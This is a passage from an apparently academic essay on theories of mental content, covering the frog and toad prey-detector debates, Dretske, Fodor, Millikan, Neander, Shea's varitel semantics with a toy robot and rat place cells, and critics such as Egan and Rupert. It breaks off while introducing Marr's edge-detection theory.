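One of the usual candidates, "small, dark and moving", does not distinguish a worm from an antiworm. For the toad, it should be something like "dark thing that is long in its direction of travel". Ewert prefers to call the cells prey detectors, since they also respond to other shapes. But he counts as prey whatever toads try to catch, including strips of card, so the cells could be prey detectors in his sense without representing real prey.

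Toads snap at the front end of a black worm moving across a white background. When the worm is white and the background black, they snap at its back end and usually miss. In both cases they aim at the end where the scene darkens as the worm moves. Whether the toad misrepresents the white worm depends on which feature the cells represent. It does if they represent where the prey's head is, but if they represent where the scene darkens, the toad represents that correctly and still misses.

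### Error, distance and coextension

The table shows when R would be correct under each candidate content, supposing that R occurs every time.

| What is in front of the frog | Fly | Food | Small dark moving thing | Retinal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| A scrap of meat on a thread | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| A pellet flying past | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
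| A large bird far away, casting the same image | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct |

Three separate problems make it hard to choose a column, and people often run them together.

The problem of error arises for the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If pellets as well as flies cause R, then R means "fly or pellet", and a frog that strikes at a pellet has made no mistake. Every apparent error would add its cause to the content in the same way, so no state could ever be in error. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the resulting contents contain an "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that the problem also affects thoughts that involve no mistake. If talk about a friend's dog reminds someone of a cat they once had, the simple theory implies that their idea of a cat is partly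 about talk of dogs.

The problem of distance is which link in the causal chain R represents. As with the guard's silhouette, R correlates at least as well with the pattern on the retina as with the fly. Lettvin's team compared the frog's eye to a man who watches clouds and reports them to a weather station. He is looking at a distribution of light, but his reports are about clouds. That is plausible for the man because he uses words that other people also use for clouds, but the frog's optic nerve has no such shared language.

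The problem of coextension concerns features that occur together at the same link. Suppose that in the ponds where frogs evolved, every small dark moving thing was a fly and every fly was food. Fodor argues that snapping at flies was then just as useful to frogs as snapping at small dark moving things, so evolution cannot have favoured one over the other.

Experiments can separate features that occur together in nature, as Ewert's did with shape and movement. They can show which features trigger R, but cannot by themselves establish that R represents those features. The main theories disagree about whether it does.

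### Functions and Fodor's objection

Most of these theories rely on biological function. On the usual account, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so the function of a heart is to pump. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. Theories that base content on functions are called teleosemantic, and they explain error in a similar way: R can be supposed to occur when there is a fly, and occur without one. (They also imply that an exact copy of a frog that formed by chance would represent nothing, as it would have no evolutionary history.)

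The heart suggests an answer to Fodor. Pumping and thumping always occur together, yet selection favoured hearts for pumping alone, because only pumping made a difference. This answer works when one of two features had no effect on survival, but in the frog several features had an effect. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that selection favours traits for a series of effects. A gene in an antelope might change the shape of its haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope could then graze on higher ground, eat better and have more young. All of these effects would help to spread the gene. Similarly, R helped frogs to survive both by responding to small dark moving things and by getting the frogs fed, and neither was a side effect of the other.

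Fodor also claims that selection cannot distinguish features that must go together, such as having three sides and having three angles. One can reply that if two features have exactly the same effects, they are one feature that we think about in two ways. By contrast, hearts and kidneys do different things, so selection can distinguish having a heart from having kidneys even if every animal with one has the other.

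### Dretske's indicators and the magnetic bacterium

Fred Dretske explains representation in terms of indication. A state of type R indicates a condition C if, given normal background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, unless local squirrels have learned to press the button. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold. But for R to represent C, Dretske requires only that R indicated C while evolution or learning was giving R its role, so R can later occur without C and misrepresent the situation.

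He saw a difficulty himself and illustrated it with ocean bacteria that cannot live with much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But the magnets do this by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so we could equally call that their function. Then the bacteria represent the field correctly, because the bar magnet did change it.

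The same is true of the frog. R's function could be to indicate flies, or to indicate the retinal pattern by which the frog detects them. Even if frogs could also hear flies, R might still represent a condition at the sense organs, "this retinal pattern or that sound", rather than flies.

In 1986 Dretske therefore restricted determinate content to creatures that can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing. For them, no fixed list of patterns and sounds would match what the state indicates. Barry Loewer objected that every animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is always finite. The restriction also excludes innate states, and Ewert reports that young toads select prey by shape before they have any experience of catching it. The frog's R would therefore probably have no determinate content on this version of the theory. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for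 having content, which brought back the problem of distance for innate states.

Fodor worried instead about the requirement that the probability be 1. If R must never have occurred without a fly while evolution was recruiting it, then ancestral frogs never struck at a drifting seed. That is hard to believe, because Lettvin's team found that almost anything small that moved could easily fool a frog.

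### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory that did not depend on evolutionary history, and in 1990 he published one in which mistakes depend on correct uses but not the other way round. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street at dusk and takes it for a cat. Paper can cause the thought of a cat only because cats do, and the paper looks like one. If cats stopped causing the thought, paper would stop too, but cats would go on causing it even if paper stopped, say because the light was better. Because the dependence runs only one way, the thought is about cats, and applying it to paper is a mistake.

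To apply this to the frog, we can imagine breaking each connection in turn. If small dark moving things no longer caused R, flies would not cause it either. But if flies evolved to be large and pale and stopped causing R, small dark moving things would still cause it. R therefore represents small dark moving things, and a frog that strikes at a pellet is not mistaken. This settles the problem of coextension even if flies and small dark moving things have always occurred together, because the theory depends on what would happen if they did not.

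However, the same test can be applied to the retinal pattern, the next link in the causal chain. If the pattern no longer caused R, small dark moving things would not cause R either. If thick fog stopped such things from producing the pattern, the pattern would still cause R. By this reasoning, R represents the pattern. The theory works better for a person's idea of a cat, which many sights, sounds and sentences can trigger, than for a state with only a few triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Fodor's laws concern an "intact" perceiver, presumably one whose senses and mind are working properly. If working properly is defined by biological function, the theory depends on the history it was meant to avoid.

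### Millikan and the consumers of a representation

Ruth Millikan looks at what happens after R occurs. She calls the systems that use a representation its consumers. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the consumers are the other beavers, which dive for cover. In the frog, one consumer is the system that aims and fires the tongue. To find the content of R, Millikan looks at the past occasions when this system helped frogs survive and reproduce, and asks what R had to correspond to for that to happen. Snapping helped only when there was food where the frog snapped, so R represents frog food, and a frog that strikes at a pellet has made a mistake.

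This theory does not require R to have been reliable. Food only had to be there often enough for the tongue-firing system to benefit frogs overall. The theory also has a plausible answer to the problem of distance, because retinal patterns don't feed frogs. One might object that they do help, since a frog cannot catch a fly without seeing it. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains how Millikan can respond. We take it as given that R has occurred and ask what else had to be true for the strike to succeed. The retinal pattern mattered only because it produced R, so it is not one of those further conditions.

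It is hard to say which of the conditions for past success belong in R's content. An infected fly does not help the frog, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is nearby. If R represents everything that past success required, its content becomes something like "food that isn't infected, with no crow about". Neander gives the example of male hoverflies, which chase females. Only females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs contributed to later generations, so on this view a male that chased a female shortly before a bat ate her misrepresented her. Millikan can exclude constant background conditions such as gravity, because they do not vary with R. She also replies that content must be something the animal's senses can detect, but critics dispute whether this rules out the overly specific contents.

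Paul Pietroski attacks Millikan's theory with an invented species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, and every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so kimu with the mutation survive. On Millikan's theory the state represents a place free of snorf, because avoiding snorf is what helped the kimu, and no kimu has ever represented red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among snorf, the kimu would walk eagerly towards it. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means there are fewer snorf in that direction. She replies that a state can represent something other than its cause. Otherwise a tortoise could hardly represent food, because it cannot see that something is nutritious.

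### Neander and the causes of a representation

Neander draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that evolution favoured some sensory systems because certain things caused them to go into certain states, and that these systems therefore have the function of responding to those things. A sensory state represents what it has the function of responding to, so the kimu's state represents red. The frog's R represents something small, dark and moving. It doesn't represent nutritiousness, because the frog's visual system was never sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, and evolution cannot have selected the system for a sensitivity it never had. For the same reason, the content includes nothing about infections or crows.

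So a frog that strikes at a pellet represents it correctly. Neander thinks this is right, since the frog's visual system is working exactly as evolution shaped it. Frogs can still make errors. Those with brain damage in the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, which are not small. Neander also argues that the contents she proposes fit the science of vision better than Millikan's do. Vision scientists describe a visual system as first representing visible properties such as size and movement, and only later anything it can infer from them. Ewert's work fits this description well, because it explains the toad's turning by the bar's shape and movement, not by whether the bar is edible.

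The harder problem for Neander is distance. Light and retinal patterns also cause R, and evolution favoured responding to them too. Her solution is that when a system has the function of responding to both a means and an end, it represents the end. The frog's visual system responds to the small dark thing by responding to the retinal pattern, and not the other way round, so it represents the small dark thing. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports that many philosophers think this fails. One reason for doubt is that the chain of means and ends continues past the small dark thing, since frogs respond to small dark things in order to catch flies, and catch flies in order to eat. Neander stops the chain by requiring sensitivity to the feature itself. But a visual system that responded equally to a nearby fly and to a distant bird casting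 the same image would be sensitive to size only in a weak sense.

Ewert's recordings from freely moving toads showed that tectal cells responded to the actual size of a square at various distances, while retinal cells responded to how large it looked. So the tectal cells track something beyond the image on the retina. But as with the guard's three cues, some complicated condition on sensory signals would match their activity at least as well.

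### Artiga's division of the problem

Marc Artiga thinks that distance and coextension, which he calls horizontal and vertical indeterminacy, need different solutions. His main example is the dragonfly. Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire only when a small target moves in a particular direction across its view, and then steer the dragonfly towards the target, which it catches about 95 per cent of the time. In Artiga's view Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem, because light on the retina does not explain how the dragonfly's motor system succeeds in getting it a meal. But if we assume for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, the prey is a mosquito and is also small, nutritious and not poisonous. Each of these properties helps to explain the meal, so her theory gives no reason to choose one of them.

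Nicholas Agar suggested that the frog represents small, dark, moving food, so that the neurons represent all of these properties together. Artiga objects that a theory should give contents close to those that scientists and common sense attribute. Assigning a single content isn't enough, because a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would do that too. He is less worried about contents such as "mosquito or flying pig", which is true whenever there is a mosquito. He thinks it unfair to expect a theory of content to explain why we should prefer natural properties to artificial combinations of this kind, since that is a general question in philosophy.

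Artiga's own proposal, explanation-based teleosemantics, keeps what is useful in Millikan's theory and appeals to explanation to reduce the remaining candidates to one. The approach has some promise for the frog. The prey's being a fly explains why it is small, moves and is nutritious, whereas its being nutritious does not explain why it moves. If the property that explains the others has priority, R represents flies, or perhaps insects. But good explanations come at many levels of detail. Artiga himself notes that one can explain a successful catch by the prey's being a mosquito, being nutritious or containing particular proteins. Any rule for choosing between these needs a justification beyond the fact that it gives the content we expected.

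### Could the content be indeterminate?

Karl Bergman thinks it may be a mistake to search for a single content. The candidates form a series, since the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. He follows Neander in calling the early members low contents and the later ones high contents. Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's observation that a low content makes R true more often, while a high content makes its truth more valuable. Suppose that R occurs 100 times, 80 times for something edible and 20 times for drifting specks. If R means "small dark moving thing", it is true all 100 times, but only 80 per cent of those lead to a meal. If R means "food", it is true only 80 times, but every true R leads to a meal. The frog's evolutionary success depended on both how often R was true and how valuable its truth was, so its history does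 not favour either content.

He adds that Millikan and Neander disagree about what a correct theory should imply for the frog, as well as about which theory is correct, so there is no agreed verdict to test a theory against. Bergman argues that the best explanation of this disagreement is that R has no single content. Dretske, David Papineau and Shea have made similar suggestions, while Egan thinks that our explanatory interests select the content.

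He compares this with vagueness to show that it would not be a disaster. No exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who aren't, and for some people there may be no fact about whether "bald" applies. The word is still meaningful, and it clearly applies to a man with no hair. Similarly, the frog's R has several candidate contents, but "pellet" is not one of them, because pellets never contributed to the survival of ancestral frogs by being pellets.

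In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. He calls a theory indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for two or more contents, and proposes to judge such theories by the same standards as any other. They should make sense of the contents that people actually attribute, and they should let content play its usual roles, which include setting a standard that a representation can fail to meet, making sense of the behaviour the representation produces, and carrying information about the world.

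Accepting indeterminacy limits what we can explain when the candidate contents apply to different things. If R is indeterminate between "food" and "small dark moving thing", there is no fact about whether a frog that strikes at a pellet has misrepresented it. We then cannot explain the wasted strike as the result of a false representation, or as bad luck following a true one. We can only describe what triggered the strike and why such strikes usually benefited frogs. For a frog this may be all we need. Artiga worries that the same reasoning would apply to many states in the human brain to which cognitive science assigns definite contents. Bergman argues that it need not apply to our beliefs, because their role in inference can give them more definite contents even on a simple teleosemantic theory. The frog case doesn't test this claim, since R leads more or less directly to a strike.

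### Which problems the theories solve

Fodor and Neander determine what a state represents by looking at what causes it. This lets them choose between features that occur together, but makes it hard to rule out that the state represents activity on the retina. Millikan appeals instead to what makes using the state worthwhile. On her account, the state represents something in the world, but that could still be any of several features of the fly.

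| Theory | Content of the frog's R | Error | Distance | Coextension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Not determinate | Solved only if we can first settle the function | Solved at best for animals that keep learning | Not solved when both features mattered to survival |
| Fodor | Small dark moving thing, or the retinal pattern | Solved for cases like the paper cat; pellets are not errors | Not solved for simple systems | Solved if the features could come apart |
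| Millikan | Frog food | Solved; pellets are errors | Largely solved | Not solved |
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | Solved; errors come mostly from damage or unusual conditions | Disputed | Solved if only one feature triggers the state |
| Artiga | Perhaps fly or insect | Solved as in Millikan's theory | Solved as in Millikan's theory | Solved only if explanation can single out one property |

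## Can a system's task settle what its variables represent?

Shea combines Neander's emphasis on a state's causes with Millikan's emphasis on its use. On his theory, a state represents a feature if it correlates with that feature and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs its task. He calls the theory varitel semantics because it extends teleosemantics with a variety of relations between internal states and the world. Knowing a system's task rules out many candidate contents, especially when the system has several variables that do different jobs, but it often leaves two or three that fit equally well.

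### Task functions

A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it across a range of inputs and external conditions. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's own contribution to keeping an organism alive can stabilise it. In an artefact, a designer's intention can take the place of a history of stabilisation.

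Task functions need not come from evolution. A child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile acquires the task function of making the parent smile. Evolution alone is also not enough. If a plant closes its flowers at night only in response to falling temperature, Shea doesn't count this as a task function, even if selection has stabilised the behaviour, because the plant responds to only one kind of input. If the plant also responds to fading light, closing its flowers becomes a very simple task function.

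Even then, the plant may not represent anything. To represent something, it must also perform its task by processing internal states that stand in some useful relation to the world. Shea gives the following rule for cases where that relation is correlation.

Suppose a system S performs its task functions by running an algorithm over internal components. The *unmediated explanatory information* in those components is the exploitable correlational information that directly helps explain how the algorithm lets S perform those functions. If a component carries such information about a condition C, it represents C.

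A correlation plays only an indirect part in an explanation if the explanation also needs a second correlation, between the condition in question and some other condition. Shea proposes that meeting the rule is enough for having content, and allows that there may be other ways to have it.

### The toy robot in numbers

Shea's toy robot, which travels along a line to a power source, has four internal variables. The variable *r* varies with the robot's position and *t* with the location of the source. The robot computes δ = *t* − *r*, and δ sets a fourth variable, *a*, which drives the wheels. At first *t* changes at random from time to time, but when the robot happens to recharge, *t* stays fixed at its current value. From then on the robot returns to the same place from many starting points, even if someone pushes it off course. Reaching the source is therefore both robust and stabilised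 by learning.

Suppose the source is at 10, so *t* = 10, and each step covers half of δ. The table compares a robot whose *r* is accurate with one whose *r* is always 3 too high.

| Step | Position with accurate *r* | δ | Position with *r* 3 too high | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 5.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6.375 | 0.625 |
| Limit | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

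The accurate robot soon gets close enough to 10 to recharge. The other robot stops at 7, where *r* is 10 and δ is 0. If *r* represents the robot's position and δ its distance from the source, both are wrong by 3, which explains why the robot fails to recharge.

Knowing what each variable represents also helps us locate the fault. If *r* were accurate but *t* had changed from 10 to 7, the robot would also stop at 7, this time because *t* misrepresented where the source is. Someone who knew only where the robot stopped could not tell whether to repair its position sensor or reset its memory of the source.

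### Why position beats brightness

Sensor activity and the brightness of a side lamp also correlate with *r*, but they help to explain how the robot reaches the source only if we add that they correlate with position. Position helps to explain this without that addition, because the robot recharges by being at the source.

Shea proposes an evidential test for finding the correlations that matter. We imagine making one correlation stronger or weaker while everything else stays fixed. The correlation is a good candidate for content if strengthening it would improve the system's chance of success more than strengthening any other, and weakening it would reduce that chance the most.

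Suppose that the robot detects its position by the lamp's brightness. The brightness corresponds to the right position on 90 per cent of runs, and *r* registers the brightness correctly on 95 per cent. If the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel out, the robot succeeds on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of runs. Making *r* a perfect guide to brightness would raise this to 90 per cent, because the brightness would still correspond to the wrong position on one run in ten. Making *r* a perfect guide to position would raise it to 100 per cent. If *r* already matches sensor activity perfectly, making it a perfect guide to sensor activity would leave the success rate at 85.5 per cent.

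The test needs restrictions, because success would depend more closely on a condition such as "the robot is at this position and there is no noise anywhere inside it" than on the robot's position alone. Shea excludes such artificial combinations because they are poor candidates for a causal explanation. He also warns that the test can mislead, for example when a backup mechanism keeps the system working after a correlation weakens.

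Sometimes the test doesn't settle what a variable represents. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a neural network model of how people sort things into categories, and supposes that someone has trained it to put objects into box A or box B. Each node in its middle layer responds to one particular object. Improving a node's correlation with that object would help the network no more than improving its correlation with the object's category, because confusing two objects from the same category doesn't send either to the wrong box. Shea decides that the node represents the particular object. If the middle layer represented the category, the output layer would only repeat it, and the explanation would leave out a step the network takes.

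The robot's variable *t* could still represent either "power source" or "place worth reaching". The power source is the only place worth reaching for the robot, so *t* correlates equally well with both, and neither explanation is more direct. Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate here, because the distinction we draw in words makes no difference to the robot.

A richer set of tasks can rule out some interpretations of a variable. Shea argues that the frog's state R does not represent food in general, since other states guide the frog to other kinds of prey. He also rejects "small dark thing", because being small and dark does not nourish a frog. Both "fly" and "flying nutritious object" remain, and he sees no reason to prefer either.

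### Systems without a history

Philosophers test theories that appeal to a system's history by imagining creatures that have no history. In the best-known example, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. Shea imagines an earthquake that hits an engineer's workshop and throws together a copy of the robot.

Like the original, the copy travels reliably to 10. Suppose a knock changes its *t* to 7 before it has ever recharged, so that it now travels just as reliably to 7. We could say that it is failing at its old task or that it is succeeding at a new one. Shea thinks no fact about the robot makes one description more correct than the other. He concludes that there is no success or failure for contents to explain, so the robot's variables do not yet represent anything.

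This changes once the robot has recharged at 10 for a while. Reaching 10 is then part of why it is still running, so if a knock sends it to 7, it has failed. On standard teleosemantic theories, a swamp creature's states never have content, however much it learns, but Shea thinks they lack content only until it has learned something or kept itself going. He also leaves open whether a swamp person would have conscious thoughts from the start, since his theory covers only simpler, unconscious states.

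The argument for including history is strongest when a system reliably goes to the wrong place. A guided missile that always miscalculates its position might land a kilometre north of its target every time. If we looked only at what the missile reliably does, we would have to count this as success. But the first recharge hardly changes how the swamp robot works. Its *r* tracks position before and after, and an engineer would explain its route to 10 the same way in both cases. Someone who wants contents to explain how the robot gets to 10, and not why getting there counts as success, has little reason to require a history.

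Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018), offer a formal counterpart of Shea's test that does not depend on the past. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that helps the system continue to exist. They compare the actual system with a hypothetical version whose correlation with the environment they have scrambled. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the system is in state *x* while the environment is in state *y*, a full scramble replaces it with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). Each state of the system and of the environment is as probable as before, but the system's state no longer carries any information about the environment's. They measure viability by how well the system keeps to a limited range of states, and the value of the information is the viability lost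 through scrambling.

We can apply the method to the robot by using its chance of recharging as a simple measure of viability. Suppose that the source is equally likely to be at any of four places and *t* always matches its location, so that *t* carries 2 bits about the source. The places form two pairs, and the robot's cable is long enough to reach from one member of a pair to the other. Fully scrambling *t* lowers the chance of recharging from 100 to 50 per cent, because *t* then indicates the right pair only half the time. Scrambling *t* only within each pair leaves the chance at 100 per cent, although *t* then carries just 1 bit. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method, only 1 of the 2 bits is therefore semantic information.

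The swamp robot would have this information from the moment the earthquake formed it. But scrambling doesn't separate "power source" from "place worth reaching" any better than Shea's test does, because it breaks the correlation with both. Tying meaning to a system's own survival is also a problem. Males of some spider species approach females that will eat them after mating. The information that guides a male to a female shortens his life, so by this measure its value to him is negative, although it explains how he finds her. Shea can say that approaching females is a task function because it helped earlier males to have offspring.

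### Place cells and structural correspondence

A system can also exploit structural correspondence. On a map, two dots may be less than 5 centimetres apart exactly when the towns they stand for are less than 5 kilometres apart. In general, a relation V among vehicles corresponds to a relation H among things in the world if some mapping *f* from vehicles to things satisfies

V(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if H(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

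for every pair of vehicles.

Such correspondences are far too easy to find. Shea points out that under some mapping the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. He therefore also requires that the system's later processing be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and that the relation in the world matter to the system's task.

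Vervet monkeys show why the first requirement matters. They have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could rank these calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey that hears the eagle call uses the correlation between that call and eagles. It does not compare the call with the other two, so the ranking plays no part in what it does.

Shea's main example of a correspondence that an animal does use involves place cells in the rat's hippocampus. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. In recordings of 32 of these cells as a rat moved freely around a square arena, one cell fired when the rat was in the top right corner and another when it was halfway down the left side. Together the cells indicate precisely where the rat is, but this alone is only a correlation. The cells' physical arrangement in the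 hippocampus does not match the layout of the arena.

The map-like relation is co-activation. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, possibly because they fired in succession as the rat explored. While a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken before. Before it sets off, they sometimes fire in a sequence that matches the route it is about to take. These sequences lead to places where the rat has found food or only seen it.

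Shea suggests that the rat's brain goes through several such sequences and the rat follows the shortest. If so, its brain uses the time between two cells' firing as a stand-in for the distance between two places. Distance matters for getting to food efficiently, so both of his requirements are met, and the co-activation of two cells represents that their places are close together. The correspondence only has to be accurate enough to explain how well the rat chooses its routes.

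These findings show that firing sequences match routes, but not that rats use the sequences to choose where to go. The neuroscientist John Krakauer has raised this objection, and Shea concedes in his reply that the evidence is not yet conclusive. Rats might instead rely on stored predictions of which places usually follow which.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp adds that much of the same evidence would fit a rat that stores a list of pairs of places, each meaning roughly "from here one can get to there". Co-activation might help the rat compile this list but play no part in planning. Shea accepts that co-activation would then not represent closeness. Co-activation would represent closeness if the rat calculated with separate chains of co-activated cells, but he agrees with Camp that these chains would not amount to a map. A map would require activity to spread through one network covering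 much of the rat's surroundings. A more decisive experiment would change the timing between cells without changing where each one fires, and then test whether the rat chose a different route.

### Do maps have a representational job?

Even if rats do plan this way, the cells might still fail Ramsey's job description challenge. Paweł Gładziejewski sets four conditions that a map-like structure must satisfy to meet the challenge, and Lee and Calder (2023) adopt and defend them in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*. The structure must correspond to something relevant to the task, and the correspondence must guide action. The system must also be able to use the structure offline, as when a rat plans a route before moving, and to detect when a poor match has caused an error.

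Lee and Calder think a structure that meets these conditions deserves to be called a representation because it works like an ordinary map. They compare this with calling the heart a pump because it moves fluid by mechanical action, as ordinary pumps do. They do not claim that every representation has to work this way.

Marco Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021) that some receptors also meet all four conditions. Ramsey treats receptors as mere causal relays, so if he is right, meeting the conditions does not make something a representation. Morgan's example of the thermostat's metal strip supports part of this argument.

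Shea can distinguish the thermostat from the rat. The possible positions of the thermostat's strip correspond to temperatures, but the heating responds only to the strip's current position. He gives a similar description of the dance that honeybees use to direct one another to nectar. Its angle varies systematically with the direction of the nectar, but a bee follows one dance without comparing it with others. In the rat, by contrast, the relation between one cell's firing and the next is supposed to affect the choice of route.

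This shows that place cells may do something receptors don't, but not that only place cells represent. One could still describe the interval between two cells' firing as one more cause in a chain. Shea avoids this difficulty because he does not share Ramsey's view of receptors. He thinks bee dances represent through correlation alone, so he doesn't need maps to separate representations from everything else.

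### Egan's objections

Shea wants causes to determine content, whatever the interests of the person studying the system. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, doubts he has achieved this. If we describe the frog's task as getting nutrients, the correlation between R and nutritious things will seem to explain the frog's success most directly, because our description already mentions nutrition. But flies and small dark moving things also cause R to fire, and the frog exploits those correlations just as much. Egan concludes that when Shea prefers the most direct explanation, he is expressing a theorist's taste for simplicity.

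Shea replies that "unmediated" describes how an outcome became stable, not how easy the explanation is to follow. Suppose a rat at location L sets off in a certain direction, finds food and learns to take that route again. A place cell that fires at L may also correlate with a black dot on the floor there. The rat found food because it set off from L, not because of the dot. Similarly, a pair of scales tips because of the objects' mass, not their size, even if the heavier objects are always larger.

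This is a good answer when the candidate features have different effects, as being at L and being near a dot do. It doesn't help with the ties that Shea accepts. Someone who reports only that R represents flies, or that *t* represents a power source, has made a choice that the causes don't determine.

Egan also argues that we can explain success without mentioning content. Shea holds that contents show what the robot's many routes to the source have in common. Egan replies that the correlations of *r* with position and *a* with speed already show this, and that saying *r* represents position is only a convenient summary.

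Shea answers that correlations may explain how the robot reaches 10, but that we need the history of recharging to explain why reaching 10 counts as success and reaching 7 as failure. But we can also describe this history without the word "represents". Shea anticipates this point in his book and replies that anyone who accepts the correlations, the algorithm and the history has accepted everything he means by representation. Egan denies that the disagreement is only about a word.

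### Does cognitive science explain success?

Robert Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, objects that cognitive scientists mainly try to explain departures from the null hypothesis (the assumption that two things are unrelated), not success and failure. For example, psychologists want to know how what people write in a reading test depends on the page they have just read. A parent might call the result a success, but that doesn't matter to the explanation.

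In other cases it is hard to identify any success. People throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, or refuse to eat fudge shaped like faeces when they know it is fudge. People shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Rupert expects explanations of many such behaviours to mention representations, and he suggests treating a history of successful learning as one of several variables that might help predict what people do.

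Shea replies that he wants to know which outcomes correct representation can explain as successes, not to define everything that cognitive science explains. He doesn't mean that these outcomes are good, since accurate representations can help someone stab a person as well as catch a falling child. He thinks delusions support his view, because they disrupt people's lives partly by misrepresenting the world. He attributes priming effects, such as the one with "stamp" and "lamp", to properties of the vehicles rather than to their contents.

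This reply supports the link between misrepresentation and failure, but it doesn't show that all contents come from past successes. Rupert doubts that one could trace the doodles on his notebook back to biological goals such as finding food and shelter. Shea doesn't claim that one could, since his theory leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious states. That makes the theory easier to defend, but it doesn't yet cover much of what psychologists study.

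### Do the two halves fit together?

Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, argues that the parts of Shea's theory do not work together. For example, Shea requires a task function to be both robust and stabilised, but counts it as robust when the bacterium *E. coli* moves away from harmful chemicals. If robustness requires so little, perhaps everything that evolution stabilises is robust, and the robustness requirement excludes nothing. If it requires more, as with a flower that needs two ways to detect evening, we can establish robustness by examining how the system works now. Sánchez thinks this would be enough to justify a representational explanation without appealing to history.

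Shea replied to Sánchez, in personal communication, that robustness and stabilisation are separate ideas that tend to occur together because of how nature works, and that robustness comes in degrees. Sánchez answers that a theory meant to exclude some systems must give us a way to tell when robustness is absent. He adds that even if robust systems always have a history of selection, we may not need to know that history to recognise them.

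Shea's examples suggest that neither requirement is redundant. The flower that responds only to temperature has a stabilised outcome that isn't robust, and the new swamp robot has a robust outcome that nothing has stabilised. Sánchez could insist that the swamp robot's variables represent something anyway, but that would return to the earlier disagreement about whether content needs a history, without showing that Shea's requirements are inconsistent.

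Sánchez raises a similar problem about how correlation and stabilisation combine to determine content. People have a brain state that varies with how many things they perceive, whether they see objects or hear tones. Shea supposes that people learn, for a reward, to report the number of objects by pressing a button and the number of tones by moving a slider. He concludes that the state represents number in general, rather than the number of objects on some occasions and the number of tones on others. Sánchez objects that we can describe this as a single task, reporting the number of items, only if we have already decided that the state represents number. Elsewhere Shea starts with the task of choosing the larger of two collections. That description already mentions number, so the correlation no longer seems needed to determine what the state represents.

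This is a reasonable criticism of the number example, where the content is almost the same as the task. It is less convincing for the robot, whose task is to reach the power source. We cannot infer from this that *r* represents position and δ represents distance. To establish that, we need to know what each variable correlates with and how the robot calculates one from the other. Correlations alone are not enough either, because *r* correlates with brightness as well as position.

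Shea describes a more complicated case, in which an animal learns to reach for a moving object. Some of its internal states track the colours of surfaces, others track small local movements, and a later state combines them to track the direction in which the whole object is moving. The later state represents that direction because the object's moving that way explains why the reach succeeds. The earlier states represent colour and local movement because these conditions together make that direction likely, just as the earlier states together produce the later one. A system with only one state between its senses and its behaviour, such as the philosophers' version of the frog, lacks these extra constraints, which may be why it has been so hard to settle what that state represents.

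## Does content belong to the system or to the explanation?

Egan's objections to Shea rest on her view that scientists supply a state's content about the outside world and choose it to suit what they want to explain. Much of the argument concerns the neuroscientist David Marr's 1970s theory of vision, because he gave an exact formula for what some early visual states compute.

### Marr's edge detector

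An image on the retina is an array of brightness values. The outlines of objects usually appear in it as sharp changes in brightness, but so do specks and surface texture, and the light may also fade gradually across a wall. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) therefore proposed smoothing the image by several amounts and looking for sharp changes in each smoothed copy.

Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian,

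G(*x*) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) exp(−*x*² / 2σ²),

where *x* is the distance from the point and σ sets the width of the bell. A good smoothing filter should draw only on nearby points, so that outlines stay in place, and it should also limit the range of scales at which brightness changes. These aims conflict, and Marr and Hildreth chose the Gaussian because it is the best possible compromise.

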